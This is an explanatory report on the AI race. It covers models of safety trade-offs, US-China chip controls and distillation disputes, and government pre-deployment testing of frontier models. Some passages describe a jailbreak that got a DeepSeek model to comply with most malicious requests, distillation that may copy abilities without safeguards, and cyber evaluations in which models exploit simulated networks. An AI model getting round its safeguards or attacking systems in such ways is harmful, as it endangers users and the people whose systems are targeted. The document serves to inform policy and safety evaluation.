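The two models give different results because a laggard in the newer one can win from behind, whereas the leader in the older one can always cut its safety enough to stay in front, which makes the laggard's gamble pointless. Stafford and colleagues think third countries may do better to reduce enmity between great powers than to widen or narrow the gap between them, since in their model reducing enmity never increases the risk. Helping a hostile laggard catch up might calm it, and helping the leader pull further away might make the laggard give up, but a small misjudgement could leave the laggard at the most dangerous distance.

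They also found that safety research may lead states to deploy a technology more boldly, which cancels out the benefit, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can settle on waiting. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, each deploys its most powerful version at every stage. An advance that cuts the chance from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore increase the overall risk. Further advances reduce it, because the states are already deploying everything they can.

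Militaries have held back from fully autonomous weapons partly because they fear terrible mistakes. Stafford and colleagues worry that a modest improvement in reliability could lead militaries to adopt such weapons. They suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold a safety discovery until they have made enough progress to reduce the danger substantially.

That advice needs caution because the percentages come from values chosen for an example, and nobody knows where a real AI system lies relative to the thresholds. Also, when enmity is high, states may already be deploying their most powerful technology, and withholding safety research would then leave it more dangerous. Frontier developers that regularly release their newest models look more like these states than like states that are waiting to deploy.

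A laggard might also agree to stay out of the race in return for some of the leader's discoveries. In another preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a bargain of this kind, in which the laggard gives up the most dangerous work. They modelled it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plays an important part in providing that help. By Stafford and Trager's account, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though alliances and other influences also kept the number down.

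Money would work less well than shared knowledge, because the leader could stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and a laggard that expected this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. If the rewards for winning are high, though, the deal works only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager found that such a deal could hold under imperfect monitoring, but they did not try to solve the practical problem of measuring how much research one country has given another.

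### When regulation helps

The models so far assume that each side works out its best move. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead uses evolutionary game theory. Developers in such a model copy whichever behaviour has been working well, so that behaviour spreads through the population.

A simplified version of their calculation covers a short race for a large prize. A safe developer that wins alone earns 1 per round. Unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, but each has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each, while two unsafe ones get 0.75(1 − p) each. When a safe developer races an unsafe one, the unsafe developer gets 1.5(1 − p) and the safe one gets nothing.

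The pair is better off being safe if 0.75(1 − p) is less than 0.5, which means p is above 33 per cent. But safe behaviour will not necessarily spread at that point. Against an even mix of opponents, safe behaviour earns 0.25 on average and unsafe behaviour earns 1.125(1 − p), so safe behaviour has the advantage only if p is above 78 per cent.

Rules that enforce safety therefore help developers only when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, developers learn to be safe without rules. Below it, the rules slow work whose benefits outweigh its risks. In longer races, Han and colleagues found conditions in which a regulator would do better to encourage risk-taking, because developers were more cautious than was good for them as a group.

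The lower limit is based only on the developers' own gains and losses. If an accident also harms the public, regulation becomes worthwhile at a lower level of risk. Stafford and Trager object more generally that in an evolutionary model, natural selection removes unsafe developers. They expect some risk whenever anyone deploys a new technology, and they expect failures to harm everyone else as well as the developer. People can also learn from a failure only if someone survives it. The model is more useful for showing that regulation depends on the level of risk and the length of the race than for estimating the limits.

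### Cooperation between companies

Most of this work treated the competitors as states or as unspecified teams. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote about companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI. In most industries, companies have reasons to make safe products even without cooperating, because customers avoid dangerous goods, injured people sue, and regulators impose standards. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures could be too weak in AI, and that each company might then spend less on safety than all of them would like.

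They identified five conditions that make cooperation easier, and these correspond to changes in the payoffs of a simple game like the prisoner's dilemma. Companies are more likely to cooperate if:

- they trust one another to do so;
- they gain a lot when everyone is careful;
- they lose little if they are careful and a rival is not;
- they gain little by exploiting a careful rival;
- they all suffer badly if nobody is careful.

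A company can change some of these conditions. Askell and colleagues recommended joint research on safety problems, more openness to outside oversight, and rewards for meeting high standards. Joint research reduces what a company gives up by being careful, and oversight gives its rivals a reason to trust its promises. The researchers also wanted to correct mistaken beliefs about how hard cooperation is, since a company that expects its rivals to cheat will probably cheat first.

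Companies have an advantage over states in cooperating, because courts and regulators can enforce rules on all of them. But companies are subject to competition law, which prohibits certain agreements between rivals, and a pact to delay products could look like one. Cooperation among American companies would also do little to reassure a company worried about a Chinese competitor.

### The harm done by race talk

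Beliefs matter in all these models except the evolutionary one, and public statements can change beliefs. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) therefore treated the language of a race as a danger separate from the race itself. They observed that people increasingly used this language about AI, sometimes in a military context, while research groups competed for a small pool of talent and countries such as China announced plans to lead the world in AI. They warned that a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They wanted AI researchers to help counter these risks, and looked for other ways to describe the technology that would encourage collaboration.

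*Racing to the Precipice* offers one way that talk could have such an effect. With a gap of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.2 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 80 per cent, with no change in anyone's technology. A leader who persuades the public that a rival's success would be a catastrophe is raising enmity in this sense. But distrust can also lead governments to use harsher language, and we cannot tell from the model how much of the distrust comes from the words.

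Some officials later drew the conclusion that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. According to Lawfare, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defence, called military AI a race in which speed wins, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

### Whether there was an arms race at all

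Other critics thought the phrase was wrong. Heather Roff, a scholar of military technology, wrote in *The Frame Problem* (2019) that it "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) responded to politicians such as Andrew Yang, who had said in a presidential debate that the United States was in danger of losing an AI arms race to China. Pascal and Hwang argued that a mixture of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better.

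In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, examined whether competition in AI fits a definition of an arms race. He pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He expected its largest long-term benefits to come from non-military uses, such as raising productivity and improving healthcare. Countries might well be racing to adopt AI across their economies, but this would not make it an arms race.

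For his test, Scharre used a definition published in 1979 by the political scientist Michael Wallace. In an arms race, two or more countries with roughly comparable power increase their military spending abnormally fast because of the rivalry between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent and sometimes as high as 20 to 25 per cent.

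Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the other conditions, but he thought AI did not meet the one on spending. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. In a later interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and still said there was no arms race in spending.

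These figures show that AI was a small part of the American military budget in 2020, but not how fast AI spending was growing, which is what Wallace's definition is about. Doubling AI spending in a single year would have raised the Pentagon's total budget by only about 0.7 per cent. The test could miss a very rapid build-up in any technology that was still cheap compared with ships, aircraft and salaries.

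It also leaves out most investment in AI, which Scharre acknowledged came from private companies. He argued that including this investment would weaken the case for an arms race, because most of it was not in weapons. This is reasonable as a matter of definition, but less reassuring when the technology is dual-use, since an army can later buy or adapt what a company has built for its customers.

Scharre thought the competition was dangerous even though it was not an arms race. He preferred to call it a security dilemma, and he described how it could leave every country worse off. Armies might hand more decisions to machines to keep up with faster opponents, until people could no longer control the fighting. Something similar has happened in financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded by halting trading automatically when prices move too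 fast, but countries at war have no regulator that could halt the fighting in the same way.

The other danger is a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armies put AI systems into service before testing them properly. This requires only that each side fears the other will be first. It can happen at any level of spending, and skipping tests may even save money, so a country could be in this kind of race without being in an arms race.

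Scharre's evidence that armed forces skip tests came from other technologies. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, killed 30 service members. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Slow bureaucracy did not prevent such shortcuts either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment but went into production before its first test flight.

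The Osprey is good evidence that haste leads to dangerous shortcuts, but weaker evidence about rivalry, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. Scharre argued that competition would add to such pressures. He recommended better testing, openness about how each country tests its systems, and talks between governments on reducing risks. He also advised governments to stop claiming that there was an AI arms race, because a rival that believed them might cut its own testing short.

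## The United States and China make AI a national contest, 2017 to 2026

Governments kept announcing an AI arms race despite Scharre's advice to stop. On 13 September 2026, President Donald Trump declared that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). By then China was nine years into a plan to lead the world in AI, and the United States had been trying for four years to stop it from getting the best AI chips.

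### National plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017 (available in English from DigiChina, 2017). The State Council wanted China to match the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry would have to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030, or about 21 per cent a year.

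The State Council was motivated partly by rivalry. It noted that other developed countries had made AI a national strategy, and it wanted China to seize the initiative. It also wanted a new source of growth for a slowing economy and better services for an ageing population. It admitted that China lagged in basic theory, high-end chips and specialist talent, and it called for ways to assess and control AI's risks by 2025.

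The United States took longer to respond. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In their final report, published in March 2021, the members warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era. They recommended that the country stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, and that the government double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. So technology executives and officials could work closely together to argue for competing with China, even though Google had left Project Maven less than three years earlier.

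### The chip controls

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and it would usually refuse to grant one. The rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology. Losing access to the chips would soon slow Chinese developers, and without the equipment China would not be able to make replacements later.

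Officials justified the controls on the grounds that the chips were critical for military advantage, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The same chips also train civilian models, so the controls held back China's commercial AI too. This is a difficult case of the security dilemma, because a measure that Americans considered defensive threatened China's economy as well as its army.

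The first rules restricted only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version with slower connections, the H800. The Commerce Department closed this gap in November 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought many H800s.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best released model on several tests of mathematics and programming. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors had seen DeepSeek's claim that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost only $5.6 million. That figure covered 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, but left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

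DeepSeek had trained on chips that it could buy legally before the rules changed, so its success was weaker evidence that the controls had failed than many people thought. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. R1 still showed that a skilled team could get close to the frontier with fewer and worse chips than Americans had expected.

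The Trump administration responded to this competition in July 2025 with *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. The plan proposed more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres, exports of complete American AI systems to allies, and stricter enforcement of chip controls. Although its overall aim was American dominance in AI, it also supported government evaluation of frontier models and research on making AI more reliable.

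American policy then loosened in one respect. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which opened the way for sales to China of some powerful chips that were no longer Nvidia's best. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of any one product to China and Macau could be no more than half of what American customers received.

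### Smuggling and remote access

Smugglers try to evade the export controls on chips. American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China. He has pleaded not guilty. The Commerce Department has also faced criticism over reports that it knowingly ignored smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

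A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary abroad. BIS has required licences for sales to these subsidiaries, wherever they are, since November 2023, but it saw a need to remind exporters of this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Renting chips was easier, because export rules applied to chips that crossed borders. A Chinese developer could train a model on chips in Malaysia without owning or moving any of them. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

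On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this route. Chip suppliers now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, more than a certain amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for a single chip is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or nearly 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* put it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which fits if each is a little over twice as powerful as an H100.

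That is far too little to train a frontier model in the usual way. But the limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones, so a customer might still rent smaller amounts in many unconnected places, which would be more useful for running models than for training them. The rule also depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because American officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass the chips on.

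The rule followed a dispute inside the government over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to act against the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Officials who want to slow China's AI also want a trade truce with China, and how strict the controls are depends on which aim is more urgent.

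### Distillation

A company short of chips can save some of the work by distilling a competitor's model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that the technique is ordinary and often legitimate. Google, for example, distils its large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

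In early 2026 the American developer Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation attempts by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The exchanges came from more than 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. A busy legitimate customer could easily send that many, which is partly why blocking distillation also risks blocking such customers.

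In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" copying of American AI models through proxy accounts (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September, three American security agencies named six companies and said the Chinese government probably knew what they were doing (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Uren, in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), doubted that the American plan to stop the copying would frighten Chinese laboratories.

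Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found strong evidence that the companies were distilling American models. But she thought distillation was probably not the main reason they could follow American companies so quickly. It mostly supplies training data and cannot copy a whole model. Chinese researchers also make advances of their own, and spies and hackers can take American secrets in other ways.

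Distillation weakens one incentive for developers to be careful. An American developer may spend months adding safeguards to a model, and a rival may then copy many of the model's abilities without necessarily keeping the safeguards. Yet Toner warned companies against using fear of theft as an excuse for secrecy. Most of what governments need to know, such as the results of safety tests, would do little to help someone copy a model.

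### What China says in reply

Chinese officials reject both the accusations and the controls. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress came from its own research and had "nothing to do with the so-called stealing of trade secrets", according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Toner's description partly supports the ministry's claim about research, but the ministry's denial does not explain the thousands of accounts.

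The same month, the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The order applies only to DeepSeek and tools built on its code, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), though officials could use the same reasoning against other Chinese developers. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) treated it as a ban on Chinese AI companies in general, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

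After the November rule on remote access, the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. It objected that the United States was now deciding what a Malaysian data centre could sell to a Chinese customer. China can also retaliate. It supplies many of the minerals that American industry needs, and its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

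### How close the contest is

Estimates of the American lead range from almost nothing to a factor of five, depending on what the researchers measured. Sources include Stanford University's annual AI Index; Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress; and two government bodies that test advanced models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

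| Source and date | What it compares | American or closed-model lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, March 2026 | Users' ratings of the best American and Chinese chat models | 2.7%, compared with 9.3% in January 2024 |
| Epoch, January 2026 | Time Chinese models took to match American ones on an index of many tests, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch, October 2025 | Time open-weight models took to match the best models of any kind | About 3 months |
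| AISI, December 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on tests including cyber tasks | About 8 months |
| Epoch, 2025 | Computing power in known AI clusters, by location | 75% in the US, 15% in China |

The gap looks smallest in the Stanford figure, which comes from a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. At a rating of about 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is 40 points, so voters would choose the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Both models can answer most of the voters' questions well. The gap is larger on harder work. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber work, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

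The open-weight figures are only a rough guide to Chinese models. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, but so have some American ones, such as Meta's older Llama series, which may be why Epoch's two averages differ. None of these comparisons covers models that companies have built but not released. CAISI's tests are useful evidence, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, so it has an institutional interest in the results.

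The American advantage in chips can be several times larger than the American lead in models without either measure being wrong, partly because developers can use computing power well or badly. A large advantage in chips also lets a country serve more users and run more experiments, which test scores do not measure. The data on chips are also limited, because Epoch's clusters contained only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and counting them by location credits a data centre in Malaysia to Malaysia, even if a Chinese company rents it.

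The gap may have narrowed again later in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost matched leading American models, according to The Straits Times. A White House official accused Moonshot of training the model on illegally obtained Nvidia chips in Thailand, and the company had not responded. A lead of a few months is short compared with the time a thorough safety programme can take, so developers on both sides have reason to think they are in the kind of close race that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

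### Being first and being everywhere

American officials and companies mostly describe winning as building the most capable system first, while Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy. In August 2025 the State Council launched an "AI Plus" programme, with targets of 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

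According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing in other ways, partly because of this policy and partly because of the limits on their industry. A developer without enough chips to train the largest model has good reason to make a cheap, efficient one, and publishing the model's weights lets customers run it on their own machines.

The difference is easy to exaggerate. China's 2017 plan also set the goal of leading the world, and the American Action Plan also promotes adoption. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. Still, Americans who assume that Beijing is racing to build AGI first may be overestimating the competitive pressure from China. Whether that should change US policy is a separate question.

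### The Chinese state and its AI companies

Civil-military fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. President Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and the 2017 AI plan called for research to move in both directions. Studies of contracts suggest a looser system than the one Americans sometimes describe, in which every breakthrough by a Chinese company goes straight to the army.

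Chinese officials can make companies help them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. American law can also compel companies, as it did Yahoo. But Apple could publicly refuse the FBI and argue its case in court, and a Chinese company has no realistic way to do this. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them.

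The Chinese government's spending on chips and AI gives it less control over the industry than one might expect. In 2024 the government began the third phase of its national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a state-backed AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in 2025. But the 2017 plan left the choice of technologies largely to companies, and DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. Stanford counted $109 billion of private investment in AI in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China. These figures exclude state money and what large companies spend on their own research.

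Two CSET studies examined Chinese military purchasing. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies, not the old state-owned arms makers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, covered 2,857 contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still among the biggest contract winners, but most of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts had no obvious state ownership.

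Private companies supply China's army, but many of them are small and specialised, and few build frontier models. Public notices of the army's purchases leave out secret contracts and don't show whether the products worked. The Straits Times reported that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain Nvidia's advanced chips, which suggests that Chinese industry does not yet supply everything they want.

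Reuters reported in June 2025 that a senior American official accused DeepSeek of willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The official said the company appeared more than 150 times in military purchasing records. These records are weak evidence of willing help, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight and any military contractor can download and use them without the company's involvement. Chinese military researchers also adapted Meta's Llama, but that did not show that Meta was working for the Chinese army.

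Companies also resist official wishes that would hurt their products. The Chinese government wanted self-reliance, and according to the *Financial Times*, it encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. After persistent technical failures, the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and tried to use Huawei's to run the model.

Policing is the clearest example of successful collaboration. Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after political unrest, and that these purchases helped to suppress later protests. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software for both police and commercial customers. Government data and orders strengthened the industry, much as military orders once strengthened American chipmakers.

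China also checks models before the public can use them. Since August 2023, companies offering public chatbots have had to assess their models' safety and register with the authorities, and regulators have tested models themselves. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000. The standard lists 31 risks, most of them concerning banned content, discrimination, business conduct and privacy. The first category is content that violates "core socialist values".

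This close supervision did little to stop criminals from misusing the models. In its September 2025 tests, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. One of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI, an American agency, chose the tests, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

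Chinese interest in other dangers has grown. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models for weaknesses, and a government-backed framework published in September 2025 discussed loss of human control. Chinese regulators can delay a chatbot's release over its political answers, and they could do the same if it helped people make weapons. They already have access to unreleased models, which American officials have to negotiate for, but have so far used it mainly to control what the models say.

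## Governments begin testing companies' models, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, a month before China's chatbot rules took effect, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have independent experts help test their most powerful new models before release, and to share information about dangers with each other and with governments. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the companies agreed to promote "safe, secure, and transparent development". They could break these promises without penalty, but pre-deployment testing by outsiders became the main way governments and companies worked together on AI safety.

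### From promises to agreements

Britain and the United States both announced institutes to test AI models in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. But in April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had still not let the British institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

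The American institute announced its first formal agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the American and British institutes had jointly tested one model from each company.

Both institutes then dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mandate emphasized national security dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the assessment of foreign models. But CAISI kept its agreements, and in May 2026 signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated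 the earlier two to fit the administration's priorities.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. One stated purpose of the agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", so the tests help officials judge the race as well as its dangers.

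Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role. A developer may therefore have to deal with both CAISI, under its own agreement, and the NSA, under the order.

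### How a test works

A pre-deployment test begins when a company agrees to it. Under the June order, a developer can give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to share it with other trusted partners. British law sets no minimum testing time, so AISI gets whatever time the company allows.

The company also chooses which version of the model the testers get. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train and adjust it, and the testers may get an earlier one than customers do. Even when a model is tested before release, the company's own staff may already be using it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but it had given its staff an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review, according to Anthropic's system card (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks).

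Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses dangerous requests, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Testers can also leave the safeguards on and try to break them, to measure how hard it would be for a customer to misuse the product.

AISI tested Mythos Preview in two parts. The first was a set of exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

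The second part used simulated networks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and tested that too, as described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

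| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | No |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI treats the newer version's results as a warning that an update to a model can matter as much as a new release. The first column alone is weak evidence for this, because a model with a true success rate of 45 per cent has about a one in four chance of three or fewer successes in ten attempts, and about the same chance of six or more. The second column is better evidence, because no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

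The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones, because they had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a related objection from sceptics, who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

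The company and the government both see test results that the public may never see. In the United States, experts from several agencies can take part in the tests and comment through the TRAINS Taskforce. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced the model, but did not include instructions that an attacker could follow.

AISI could not have delayed the release, and neither could CAISI under its agreements. Anthropic decided to give Mythos Preview only to a few partners for defensive work, after finding that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company noted that its own safety framework had not required it to restrict access.

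### Why companies hold back

Companies have practical reasons to limit access. A model without safeguards would be dangerous if stolen, and a government tester could take what they learned to a competitor. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted of stealing AI secrets, which shows that insiders can be a threat. The June order responds to these fears by making access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider threats. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

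Protecting secrets can give a company some control over what testers tell the public. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, let OpenAI's legal and communications staff review and approve its report on GPT-5 because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the test. This arrangement may have let METR learn more, but readers had to trust that OpenAI had not removed anything important.

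Testing also takes time. One of Epoch's estimates puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a 30-day wait would use up about a seventh of it. The wait delays the release less, or not at all, if the company needs those weeks anyway to prepare the launch. Testers, though, complain of having too little time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models, after allowing months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible for standard questions, but less so for tests in which a person tries one approach after another.

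The institutes' best argument for testing is that they find problems the companies have missed. In July 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web. CAISI later found two new security flaws in the released version that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Companies have reason to want this kind of help, since such flaws would anger customers, but they have less reason to welcome a finding that a model works as intended but is too dangerous to sell.

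### When a company says no

AISI depends on foreign companies for nearly everything it tests. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although comparable American organisations had access. This was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason for the decision. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, British officials feared that American developers were becoming "protectionist".

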